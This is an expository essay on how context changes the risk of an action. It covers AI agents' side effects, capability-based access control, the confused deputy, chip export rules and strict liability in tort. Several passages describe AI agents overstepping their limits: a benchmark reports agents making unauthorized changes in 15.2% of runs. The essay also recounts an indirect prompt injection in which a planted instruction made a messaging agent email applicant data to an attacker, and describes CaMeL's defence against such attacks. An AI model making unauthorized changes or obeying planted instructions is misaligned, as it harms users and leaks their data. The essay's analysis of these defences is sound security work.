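*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses what the user authorized as the baseline, rather than doing nothing. It counts any change an agent makes without permission as a side effect. Eleven models each attempted 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agent made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 9.4% when the item to be changed stood alone and 22.1% when it was part of something larger, such as a series of meetings. This fits the view that side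 effects depend on the state of the environment, although the tasks in the two groups also differed in other ways.

Telling three of the models to seek confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71%, but lowered the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points. The number of unauthorized changes doesn't measure harm. An extra comment on an internal ticket counts as much as cancelling a whole series of meetings, and a change that the user authorized isn't counted even if it is ruinous.

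## What the actor's authority and trustworthiness add

Only an agent with the right credentials can restore a directory it has deleted, so the danger of a command depends partly on what its actor is able to do. It also depends on what the actor is likely to do. A burglar outside a bank vault would probably take the money but can't get in, while the manager who knows the combination could take it but probably won't. In the measure c(h, s, a, i), i stands for both ability and likely behavior. Treating them separately helps because an administrator can look up an actor's permissions but has to estimate how the actor will behave.

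### Two ways to store permissions

Computer scientists often describe permissions with an *access matrix*, a table with a row for each subject (a person or program that acts) and a column for each resource, such as a file. Each cell lists what the subject may do to the resource.

A computer can store this table by column or by row. Each column is an *access control list*, which records who may read or change a particular file. Each row belongs to a subject and can be stored as a list of *capabilities*, which are unforgeable references that each name a resource and permit its use.

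Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that access control lists and capabilities are not equivalent, though many people have concluded that they are because both kinds of list come from the same table. With access control lists, a program requests a file by name and the system looks up whether the program may open it, so the name can come from one person and the permission from another. With capabilities, the name and the permission always arrive together. This difference explains how a company called Tymshare lost its billing records.

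### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. The compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX.

1. A customer running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and an instruction in the compiler wrote the output to that file.
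2. Tymshare wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so it had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To make this possible, it gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory.
3. The same directory held BILL, the file of billing information.
4. A customer who had learned this name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's licence and opened the file. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

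The relevant part of the access matrix looks like this.

| Who is acting | Customer's own files | STAT | BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | write | none | none |
| The compiler on the customer's behalf, before the licence | write | none | none |
| The compiler on the customer's behalf, after the licence | write | write | write |

Nobody had changed the instruction that did the damage. If the customer had made the same request before Tymshare granted the licence, the operating system would have refused it, and BILL would have been safe. Hardy says that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. To discover the error, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

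A reviewer's approval of a piece of code holds only for a particular set of permissions. An administrator can invalidate it by changing those permissions, even if the code stays the same.

The obvious repairs didn't work well. The compiler could not refuse to write in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused to write to BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and the compiler would have needed an update for each new one. Tymshare then let the compiler declare whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. That would have stopped the attack, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority.

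Hardy calls the compiler a *confused deputy*. It acted for the customer when it wrote debugging output and for Tymshare when it wrote statistics, and it had no way to keep the two authorities separate. With capabilities, Tymshare would have given it a reference to STAT alone, and the customer would have had to supply a reference to the debugging file. The customer could not have supplied a reference to BILL, because the customer didn't have one.

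A hotel car park works similarly. If the valet has a key to every car and guests only have to say which one they want, a guest can ask for somebody else's car. Guests can't do this if they have to hand over the key themselves.

However, Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities do not prevent every attack, because an attacker can influence a deputy's choice without naming the target. For example, a program might properly hold references to two files and overwrite one of them according to a number the user types. The user never supplies a reference to either file but still decides which one the program overwrites. They found restrictions on programs under which capabilities would stop all such attacks, but these make a programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. They also studied a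 different remedy, tracking where each value came from.

### A limit on the worst case

Permissions let a supervisor limit the harm without assessing each command. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), compare two ways of copying a file on a Unix computer. The program cp receives the names of two files. To open whichever files the user might name, it needs access to all the files that the user can open. With the program cat, the user's command interpreter can open the two files first and pass along only the open connections. Both methods produce the same copy, but cat needs access to just two files. (On ordinary systems it runs with all the user's authority anyway, which Miller and Shapiro consider a mistake.)

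We can write the limit as

c(s, a, i) ≤ W(s, A(i)),

where A(i) is everything that actor i can affect and W is the largest loss that anyone could cause by interfering with those things in any combination. Suppose losing all the user's files would cost €200,000, and losing the two files involved in the copy would cost €300. A malicious version of cp could do €200,000 of damage, but a malicious version of cat with only the two connections could do no more than €300. The command a does not appear on the right-hand side, so the limit covers commands that nobody has thought of.

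The words "in any combination" matter because of backups. Losing either of two copies may do almost no harm while losing both ruins a company, so adding up the separate losses would understate the danger of an account that can destroy both. At GitLab, an account that could write to only one of the two database servers could not have destroyed both live copies by itself.

This limit is a worst-case score for an actor, and like a worst-case score for a command, it can be too loose to help. GitLab needed someone who could repair its servers, and for that engineer the limit is the loss of the database, whether the next command lists the files or deletes them. The limit can therefore help a company decide who should have access, but not which of the engineer's commands to stop.

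OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends limits of this kind to companies that use AI agents. It defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone else has to make an independent decision. If an agent needs approval to send the replies it drafts to customers, that limits the harm from a bad reply but doesn't undo the agent's reading of confidential records.

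OpenAI's guide also describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a software subscription is about to lapse. Renewing it would commit the company to a contract nobody asked for, but a permissions check alone would not catch this if the agent is allowed to pay that supplier that amount.

### Authority that spreads

An actor may be able to cause effects that its own permissions don't cover. Miller and Shapiro distinguish *permission*, which covers what a program may do to things it can access directly, from *authority*, which includes the effects it can cause through others. If Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, Bob can still learn its contents if Alice sends him copies, so he has the authority to read the file without the permission. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of both terms in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

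In the kind of capability system Miller and Shapiro describe, programs can pass references only along connections they already have. If no chain of references connects Bob to the file, he will never gain access to it, whatever he and the others do. If there is a chain, he might, and an analyst can rule that out only by knowing how the programs along the chain behave. For instance, Alice could give Bob access through a small forwarding program that she can switch off. Switching it off also cuts off anyone to whom Bob has passed the access, but an analyst who ignored the forwarder's code could not rule out that they still had it.

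Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can always determine whether a right can leak. In their model, a protection system consists of an access matrix and a list of permitted commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are in the matrix. If they are, it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands could put it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

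Their proof shows that such a system can imitate any Turing machine, an idealized computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each cell of the tape corresponds to a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. A right that the subject has over itself represents the symbol in its cell. The subject at the machine's current position also has a right representing the machine's internal state. Each step of the machine becomes one command, which checks for the old rights and replaces them with new ones. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, none can predict leaks for every protection system.

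However, Harrison and colleagues showed that the question is decidable if each command makes only one change to the matrix, though this rules out even a command that creates a file and records its owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected a proof about how hard this case is. The question is also decidable if commands can't create anything new, although the calculation probably takes exponential time.

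More practical systems can be much easier to analyse. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year that can be analysed in time proportional to its size. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a "myth" that leaks are undecidable wherever owners control access to their own files. They give an algorithm for one well-known scheme of this kind. Its running time grows with the cube of the input size, so doubling the input makes it take about eight times as long.

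But these analyses of permissions depend on whom we trust, so they can require assumptions about behaviour. A file's owner can give anyone access, so if we don't trust the owner, the answer is trivially that access can leak. Harrison and colleagues suggested removing trusted subjects from the matrix before looking for leaks. Li and Tripunitara object that a trusted subject who never starts a change may still serve as an intermediary for others, so they keep trusted subjects in the matrix and assume only that these subjects start no changes.

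### A deputy that reads other people's mail

An AI agent built on a language model easily becomes what Hardy called a confused deputy. It acts with its user's authority while reading emails and web pages written by strangers, and it receives both the user's instructions and the strangers' words as text. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a document, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

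CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides such an agent in two. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One language model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted content, and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order. Another model reads the untrusted content but cannot use tools. As the program runs, separate software records where each piece of data came from and checks each tool call against the company's rules before allowing it. For example, a rule might forbid emailing private data to anyone not authorized to read it.

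The same email command from the same agent can therefore be allowed or blocked depending on where its contents came from. CaMeL calls its data labels "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's references, they describe data and do not by themselves give access to anything.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that use tools, while completing a comparable share of ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) found that no attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 30% of the ordinary tasks. A lighter defence that marks untrusted text completed 60%, with a security score of 65 out of 100. The AgentSys researchers had an interest in the comparison because they were presenting a rival system, and the result may depend on their set-up, but both papers agree about CaMeL's security.

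CaMeL also takes more resources to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output for the median AgentDojo task as with no defence. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that somebody has to manage the rules. The extra computation may be avoidable, since *Kairos* (2026), a later system that usually checks an agent's effects without using a language model, reports 17.7% overhead on runs without an attack.

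Peters-Gill and colleagues then asked whether a team of agents is safe if each member uses CaMeL. They set up three agents, one to coordinate, one to search a database and one to send messages, and asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated this instruction as untrusted data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and sent the summary to both Julie and the attacker.

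In a larger test with five language models, 12.9% of attacks on such teams succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. A new version, which passes instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, reduced this to 0.0%. The new version completed fewer ordinary tasks, though only modestly fewer with the most capable models. None of these tests included rules about where data may go, so they measure only how well the agents' plans were protected.

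CaMeL protects the user's instructions, however bad they are. If an engineer asks it to delete a directory on the wrong server, CaMeL trusts the request and protects the plan that carries it out. A company could add a rule against such deletions, but no one could tell from the command's origin that it was a mistake.

### How likely the actor is to cause harm

Limits on authority treat an honest employee and a spy with the same permissions alike. Military rules for classified documents do distinguish between people, but crudely. Each document has a sensitivity level and each person a clearance level, and people may read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as its sensitivity. (They may also need approval for its subject.)

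Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, proposed replacing this yes-or-no rule with an estimate of the expected loss. Their team came from IBM and the US Department of Defense. The basic formula is

risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorized disclosure.

A document's value is aᵒˡ, where ol is its sensitivity level, so with a = 10 each level is worth ten times the one below. The probability depends on a *temptation index*,

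TI = a^(−(sl − ol)) / (m − ol),

where sl is the reader's clearance level and m is a number above the highest sensitivity that the system handles. Temptation rises with the document's sensitivity and falls with the reader's clearance, but it never reaches zero, because Cheng and colleagues believe that nobody is completely trustworthy. As the sensitivity approaches m, the index grows without limit, which reflects their view that a machine should not make decisions about documents that sensitive.

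An S-shaped curve turns the index into a probability:

P₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(TI − mid))).

Here mid is the level of temptation at which there is a 50% chance of a leak, and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a = 10, m = 6, k = 1 and mid = 5, and nobody leaks anything by accident. Three people ask to read the same document, which has sensitivity 4 and is therefore worth 10,000.

| Reader's clearance | Temptation index | Probability of a leak | Risk |
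|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.7% | about 70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.1% | about 110 |
| 3 | 5 | 50% | 5,000 |

The document and the act of reading it are the same in each row, but the risk is about 71 times as high for the last reader as for the first. The traditional rule would admit the first two readers and refuse the third. Cheng and colleagues would instead set two boundaries, say 100 and 1,000. The first reader gets the document freely. The second gets it with some precaution, such as closer auditing, and uses up 10 units of a personal risk budget, the amount by which the risk exceeds the lower boundary. The third is refused unless the organization raises the upper boundary, as a brokerage might when a market crisis makes withholding information more costly.

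### Guesses with decimal places

Where do the probabilities come from? Cheng and colleagues admit that assigning them is "a guess", and reply that all access control decisions are guesses. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers the traditional rule, which in effect sets the probability of a leak at 0 for people with enough clearance and at 1 for everyone else. Neither figure is believable. As Cheng and colleagues point out, most leaks of classified information come from people with high clearance. (This doesn't mean that clearance is worthless, since those are also the people who see the most secrets.)

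Still, the conclusions can depend heavily on the guesses. In their own example, Cheng and colleagues use m = 11 and mid = 3, which makes the risks for the same three readers about 480, 540 and 1,720. The order is the same because it follows from the assumption that people with higher clearance are less tempted, but the last reader is now less than four times as risky as the first.

When the documents also differ, the choice of settings can change which request is riskier. Compare the reader with clearance 3 who wants the level-4 document with a reader with clearance 5 who wants a level-5 document worth 100,000. With the illustrative settings, the risks are 5,000 and about 1,800, so the first request looks worse, but with the paper's settings they are about 1,720 and 5,560, so the second does. Cheng and colleagues recommend adjusting the parameters with experience, but an organization that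 has few leaks, or fails to discover them, will learn slowly.

Clearance also measures only one kind of trustworthiness. Suppose the reader with clearance 5 is loyal but careless, and has a 20% chance of leaving the document on a train. Combined with the 0.7% chance of a deliberate leak, the total chance of exposure is about 20.6%, which raises the risk from 70 to about 2,060. A background check that looks only for disloyalty would miss almost all of this risk.

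The model has a second probability, P₂, for accidental leaks, but this doesn't solve the problem. The estimated chance of a slip depends on the document's subject, not on the individual reader. The model then reduces it according to how strongly the reader needs the information, because organizations accept more risk when the need is greater. If the chance of a slip is 5% and the organization accepts all of that risk for one reader but only a fifth of it for another, P₂ is 0 for the first and 4% for the second. Two equally careless readers with clearance 5 would then score about 70 and 470. The score is no longer an estimate of expected harm, because it also includes a judgement about how much harm is worth accepting.

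The engineer who wiped GitLab's primary server was trusted and made a mistake. Nothing in GitLab's account suggests disloyalty, so measuring temptation would not have helped predict the mistake. A useful estimate of the risk would need to account for the engineer's skill at that task, and perhaps how tired the engineer was that night. Even then, it would apply only to that person doing that kind of work, since a database expert may be a novice with networks.

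Limits on authority don't require any of these estimates. They work equally well against malice, carelessness and confusion, which is presumably why OpenAI's guide says that controls must remain effective when agents are "mistaken or misaligned". Where an estimate is available, multiplying the chance that the actor does something harmful by the most harm its authority allows gives an upper limit on the expected loss. That limit is 200 for a careless actor with a 20% chance of error and access to things worth 1,000, but 10,000 for a careful one with a 0.1% chance of error and access to things worth 10 million.

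Changing what people can do is also usually quicker than changing how they behave. Cheng and colleagues observe that nobody can be made more trustworthy instantly, and suggest measures such as confining a risky reader's programs to a secure environment or limiting how fast information reaches them.

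## Export controls and tort law

Export law usually deals with *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses, in two steps. A machine tool that shapes parts for washing machines, for example, might also shape parts for missiles. Governments first publish a list of goods that need a licence. Officials then decide whether to grant one by considering the destination, the *end user* (whoever finally receives the goods) and the *end use* (what the end user will do with them). The list resembles c(a) because it depends on the item alone, while the licensing decision resembles c(h, s, a, i).

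### How an item gets onto the list

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use goods. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), members control dual-use goods that are major or key elements in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Before listing an item, they also consider

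- whether countries outside the group can supply it
- whether governments can control its export effectively
- whether they can specify it clearly and objectively
- whether another export-control regime already covers it, in which case they normally leave it off.

Because the lists need clear specifications, they tend to describe properties of the goods themselves, even though governments care about the uses. Two officials who measure how precisely a machine tool cuts will get the same result, but neither can measure whether it will one day make missile parts. An entry such as "machine tools for making missiles" would leave exporters guessing about their customers, whereas they can look up a cutting tolerance in the manual.

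Members apply the same controls to surplus military equipment as to new equipment. In almost all cases, they also apply the same controls to demilitarised equipment that somebody could turn back into a weapon. The controls depend on the equipment's capacity, or hazard, whatever its present owner intends.

Whether an item belongs on a control list depends partly on its foreign availability. If a country outside the group starts selling a comparable machine tool, the case for controlling the original gets weaker, even though the tool itself hasn't changed, because refusing a sale achieves little if the buyer can buy one elsewhere. In effect, officials compare the sale with a baseline in which the buyer gets the tool from someone else.

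Members also divide the list into tiers, which determine how much officials find out before a sale. For goods in the lower tiers, a government may issue a general licence that lets exporters send unlimited quantities to a group of countries. For goods on the Very Sensitive List, the recommended practice is to decide case by case. Officials consider whether the quantity and technical level suit the stated use and whether the end user is genuine, and they may visit the buyer before the sale and check on the goods afterwards. This is probably the best use for a context-free grade, since it helps officials choose which sales to examine closely but doesn't determine whether they should approve them.

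### How much can count as dual-use?

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement narrow the term "dual-use" by requiring a major or key contribution to military capabilities. If any possible military use were enough, the term would cover almost everything, because almost anything can help somebody make or use a weapon, including trucks, laptops and fertilizer.

The philosopher John Forge proposed another way to narrow the definition in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (2010). He argued that the classification should take account of people's actual capacity and willingness to put a thing to bad use. A chemical could then become dual-use when a group that wants to make bombs learns how to use it, and cease to be dual-use when the group disbands. This seems to track risk better than a list of properties does, but it requires knowledge of the group that a customs officer inspecting a drum of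 the chemical can't be expected to have. Forge's definition therefore lacks the clear and objective specification that makes a list workable.

### Goods that are on no list

A *catch-all* control covers unlisted goods when the use or the user is worrying enough. In 2003, Wassenaar Arrangement members agreed on one for unlisted dual-use goods going to a country under a binding UN arms embargo or a regional one that the exporting country observes. An exporter needs permission if the authorities tell them that the goods are or may be for a military end use. An exporter who already knows about such a use must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

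Under this agreement, a manufacturer needs no permission to sell an unlisted diesel engine to a fishing company in an embargoed country. But the authorities can stop a sale of the same engine to the same country if they or the manufacturer know that the buyer plans to put it in a tank.

This control is based on evidence-relative risk. If the buyer invents the fishing company and nobody finds out, the engine is exported without a check, however dangerous the sale actually is. The manufacturer may also be better off not asking questions, much as Jill could keep her decision about the three drugs simple by not calling the pharmacist. This may be why members adopted a list of advisory questions for exporters alongside the agreement.

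A catch-all still relies partly on lists. The agreement suggests defining "military end use" as use together with an item on the country's own list of military goods. The engine meets this definition because tanks are on that list.

### The American chip rules of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US controls on dual-use exports, changed its treatment of advanced computer chips several times in 2026. Companies use these chips to train and run AI models. For sales to China, BIS had been reviewing applications under a presumption of denial, which means that an applicant should expect a refusal. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, a chip can instead get case-by-case review if it falls below two thresholds:

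- total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, where TPP measures how much calculation the chip can do per second, adjusted for the precision of the numbers
- memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The thresholds easily pass the Wassenaar test because a laboratory can check them. An independent laboratory in the United States, with no financial stake in the sale, must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.

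A laboratory could not check the other conditions by examining a chip. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. The chips must not be for military use or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The buyer must have procedures to stop prohibited users from using the chips over the internet, and the exporter must name any intended remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

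There is also a limit on volume. For each chip model, the total processing performance an exporter ships to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If a company has shipped 100,000 chips of one model in the United States, it can meet this condition for 50,000 sent to China. The 50,001st chip would be identical to the others but would not meet the condition, so its treatment depends on the record of earlier sales, the h in c(h, s, a, i).

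Even below the thresholds, the route and the recipient can change the outcome.

| Sale of a chip below both thresholds | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|
| From the US to a user in China, with all the certifications | case by case |
| From the US to a user in China, without them | presumption of denial |
| From a third country to a user in China | presumption of denial |
| From the US to a Chinese company's office in Singapore | presumption of denial |

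In the last row, a Chinese company can get case-by-case review for chips it will use in Shanghai, but should expect a refusal if it wants the same chips for Singapore. The requirement for testing in the United States may explain why chips already abroad don't qualify, but it doesn't explain the different treatment of Shanghai and Singapore. The chips seem unlikely to be more dangerous in Singapore, so the rule can't be based on danger alone.

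BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself is. BIS had introduced this requirement in November 2023, but exporters were unsure whether it still applied after the agency decided not to enforce a later rule. An exporter selling the same chip to two companies in the same Dublin office block might therefore need a licence for only one of the sales.

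### Renting a chip instead of buying it

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its export regulations. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent one in a data centre abroad. For most purposes, a chip's location matters little if the same people are using it, so a rule about shipments failed to prevent much of what it was meant to.

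BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to stop companies from getting round the restrictions in this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. A data centre would need at least 572 chips below the January threshold to exceed that, since 571 chips at 21,000 TPP each total 11,991,000. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked and run as a unified whole, so an operator can't stay under the limit just by spreading the chips over several buildings.

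The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a data centre buys chips for local customers, then rents them to Chinese companies and so exceeds the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement can then apply even if the current owner had no part in the original export. The chips' legal status changes because the customers have changed, even though the chips have the same specifications and have not moved.

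The same rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt, though exporters must report them. BIS is using nationality as a convenient substitute for trustworthiness, much as military rules use clearance levels, and it can go wrong in the same way, by exempting sales to an American subsidiary with a dishonest manager while requiring a licence for sales to a scrupulous Malaysian university.

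BIS has not settled how far to trace ownership in other parts of its regulations. In 2025 it issued a rule that applied some controls on listed companies to their affiliates, then suspended the rule for a year. In November 2026, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### Are lists worth having?

Lists give exporters certainty, because a manufacturer knows before signing a contract whether a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000. Officials don't have to work out what the buyer intends, and the chip's classification doesn't depend on whether the buyer is honest about the end use. Enforcement is also easier, because a laboratory in the United States can test a sample, while checking a promise about remote users may mean monitoring a data centre on another continent for years.

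Deciding case by case takes more work and leaves more room for pressure. BIS expected about 100 additional licence applications a year after the January change, since companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect a refusal. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, on the word of three people with knowledge of the matter, that the official in charge of BIS pressed staff to speed up approvals. If that is right, having the context in the file does not guarantee that anyone has time to think about it. (A list isn't immune to pressure, of course. Somebody has to choose the thresholds.)

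The first objection to lists is that they cover too much. A hospital that wants a listed chip to analyse scans needs the same licence as a weapons laboratory. Lists also go out of date because chips get faster every year, and a threshold that picks out the most advanced ones today will cover ordinary ones later unless somebody raises it. A threshold for each chip also does not account for what a buyer can do with many. A thousand chips with a TPP of 10,000 have the same total TPP as 500 with a TPP of 20,000. The November rule partly corrects this by counting the total in a data centre. Wassenaar Arrangement guidance on conventional arms includes a similar warning that one weapon may not be destabilising by itself but may become so in combination with other equipment.

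The most serious objection to control lists is that people can misuse goods that are not on them. Catch-all controls cover unlisted goods, but only when somebody knows or suspects how the goods will be used, and lists were meant to work without that information. Governments have understandably kept both. The list sets a default for the many sales about which officials know little, and they can depart from it when they know more.

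### A leaking tank car

American tort law, which lets people sue others for harming them, also separates a general grade for a type of activity from a judgement about the particular case. Usually the person who caused the harm has to pay only if they were *negligent*, meaning they failed to take reasonable care. For a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting, courts impose *strict liability*, and the person has to pay however careful they were.

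The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, gives courts six factors for deciding which activities belong in that group:

- (a) a high degree of risk of some harm
- (b) the likelihood that the harm will be great
- (c) the inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care
- (d) the extent to which the activity is uncommon
- (e) the inappropriateness of the activity to the place
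- (f) the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Factors (a) and (b) are roughly the probability and the loss in the formula for expected harm. The other factors concern the actor's precautions, other people's habits, the location and the benefits.

The best-known application began in January 1979, when a railway tank car started leaking acrylonitrile, a flammable, highly toxic and possibly carcinogenic chemical, at a rail yard in the suburbs south of Chicago (Sykes 2007, *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*). American Cyanamid had made the chemical in Louisiana, loaded it into a car it had leased, and was shipping it to one of its plants on the East Coast. The yard belonged to the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, a local switching line. About 3,000 residents had to leave their homes. Nobody was hurt, but 4,000 gallons escaped, and the state ordered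 the railroad to clean up, which cost just under $1 million. The railroad sued Cyanamid for the money, claiming both negligence and strict liability.

The district court found Cyanamid strictly liable for shipping the chemical in bulk through a residential area. It gave most weight to factor (e), whether the activity was inappropriate to the place. The court considered a place inappropriate if an accident there was likely to do much more harm than one elsewhere, and it found this was true of a rail yard beside thousands of homes.

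Cyanamid appealed, and in 1990 Judge Richard Posner reversed the decision. He wrote that abnormal dangerousness is "a property not of substances, but of activities". The court therefore had to consider the activity of shipping acrylonitrile, and the chemical's toxicity was not enough to make that activity abnormally dangerous. Many chemicals that travel by rail are at least as hazardous.

Posner started from factor (c). If people can avoid accidents by being careful, negligence law already gives them a reason to be careful. Strict liability is useful where care is not enough, because it gives people a reason to move the activity, change it or do less of it. His model case was *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden and a crowd trampled the vegetables. Balloonists of the time could not steer well enough to prevent this, but they could have flown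 somewhere emptier. Acrylonitrile, by contrast, doesn't corrode tank cars, so a carefully maintained car would hardly ever leak, and Posner thought carelessness had caused this spill.

Invented figures show how this reasoning depends on the actor. Suppose a careful shipper has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a spill and a careless one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If half of all shippers are careless, the average is about 1 in 2,000. Suppose another activity goes wrong 1 time in 2,000 however careful people are. The averages are the same, but on Posner's reasoning only the second activity is a candidate for strict liability. The courts described Cyanamid's activity in much the same way, as moving acrylonitrile by rail through a populated area, and disagreed mostly about how much danger remained if everybody took care.

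Posner also rejected the argument from location. The hubs of the American rail network are in cities, and a detour might be longer or use poorer track. Suppose that a shipment through the city has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $20 million spill, while a rural route has six times the chance of a $4 million spill. The expected harm is $200 through the city and $240 around it, so the city route is safer even though a spill there would be worse. Posner suggested that the housing might be the inappropriate use of the land. He compared living there to building a home between the runways at O'Hare, Chicago's main airport.

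### What a critic made of the opinion

Sykes, a law professor who had taught the case for years, thought the outcome was sensible but much of the reasoning was weak, for which he blamed the Restatement more than Posner. He called the inclusion of factor (e), on location, "simply a mistake" because courts can already consider location in a negligence case. They treat a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent (B < P · L, in the usual notation), and choosing a safer place is a precaution. When Posner decided that rerouting made no sense, he was in effect deciding that the route was not negligent. The drafters of the Restatement (Third) dropped factor (e) and suggested in their commentary that location matters at most for judging how large the risk is and how common the activity is.

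Location still counts under the newer approach as one of the facts that determine the risk, so the change does not support context-free grades. Location is no longer a separate item that a court might count twice.

Sykes also disputed that strict liability follows from unavoidable danger. If care can't remove a risk, somebody has to bear the remaining losses, and making the shipper pay for them gives the neighbours less reason to move away. He thought a court could only guess whether the effect on the shipper or on the neighbours was larger in Chicago. The balloon case was easier, since hardly anyone would rearrange a vegetable garden for fear of balloons. The danger of an activity therefore depends partly on how its potential victims respond to the liability rule, which is a matter of context rather than a property of the substance or the shipper.

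Finally, proving carelessness was harder than Posner's opinion suggested. After he sent the case back, the railroad asked for judgment on its negligence claim without a trial. The court refused because Cyanamid had offered some evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car. Several companies had handled the car, and a victim who can't show which of them was careless may recover nothing. Posner had accepted that strict liability makes more sense when an accident destroys the evidence, as when a petrol tanker explodes. Sykes points out that the evidence can be inadequate even when nothing explodes. A rule that depends on what the actor did works poorly when courts can't find that out.

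### Who may use a powerful AI model

AI companies have started to make access to some models depend on who the user is. A model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws is dual-use in the ordinary sense, because it is useful both to the people who maintain the software and to anyone who wants to break into it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

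In June, Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. How a request is treated depends on its content, whereas under Glasswing it depended on who the user was.

A request to find the flaw in a mail server can read the same whether it comes from the server's administrator or from a thief, so a safeguard that considers only the request must give the stronger model to both or to neither. Vetting users avoids this problem, but a volunteer who maintains an important program alone may never get onto the list of approved organizations, and an approved organization may have a careless employee or a stolen password.

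## AI agents judged with and without context

An AI agent acts through *tool calls*. Its language model writes a request in a fixed format, for example to delete a named file, and ordinary software carries it out. A tool call is a command in the sense used so far, and whoever builds the tool can grade its risk before anyone knows what a particular call will do.

### Labels attached to tools

Model Context Protocol (2026), a post by the maintainers of a standard for connecting agents to tools, describes one such grading scheme. Since March 2025, suppliers have been able to give each tool four yes-or-no labels.

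| Label | Question | Answer if the supplier gives none |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave everything as it was? | no |
| Destructive | Can its changes destroy things as well as add them? | yes |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | no |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | yes |

The last column is effectively a worst-case grade. An agent's software is supposed to treat an unlabelled tool as one that can destroy things and reach the outside world. But many suppliers attach no labels, and programs differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

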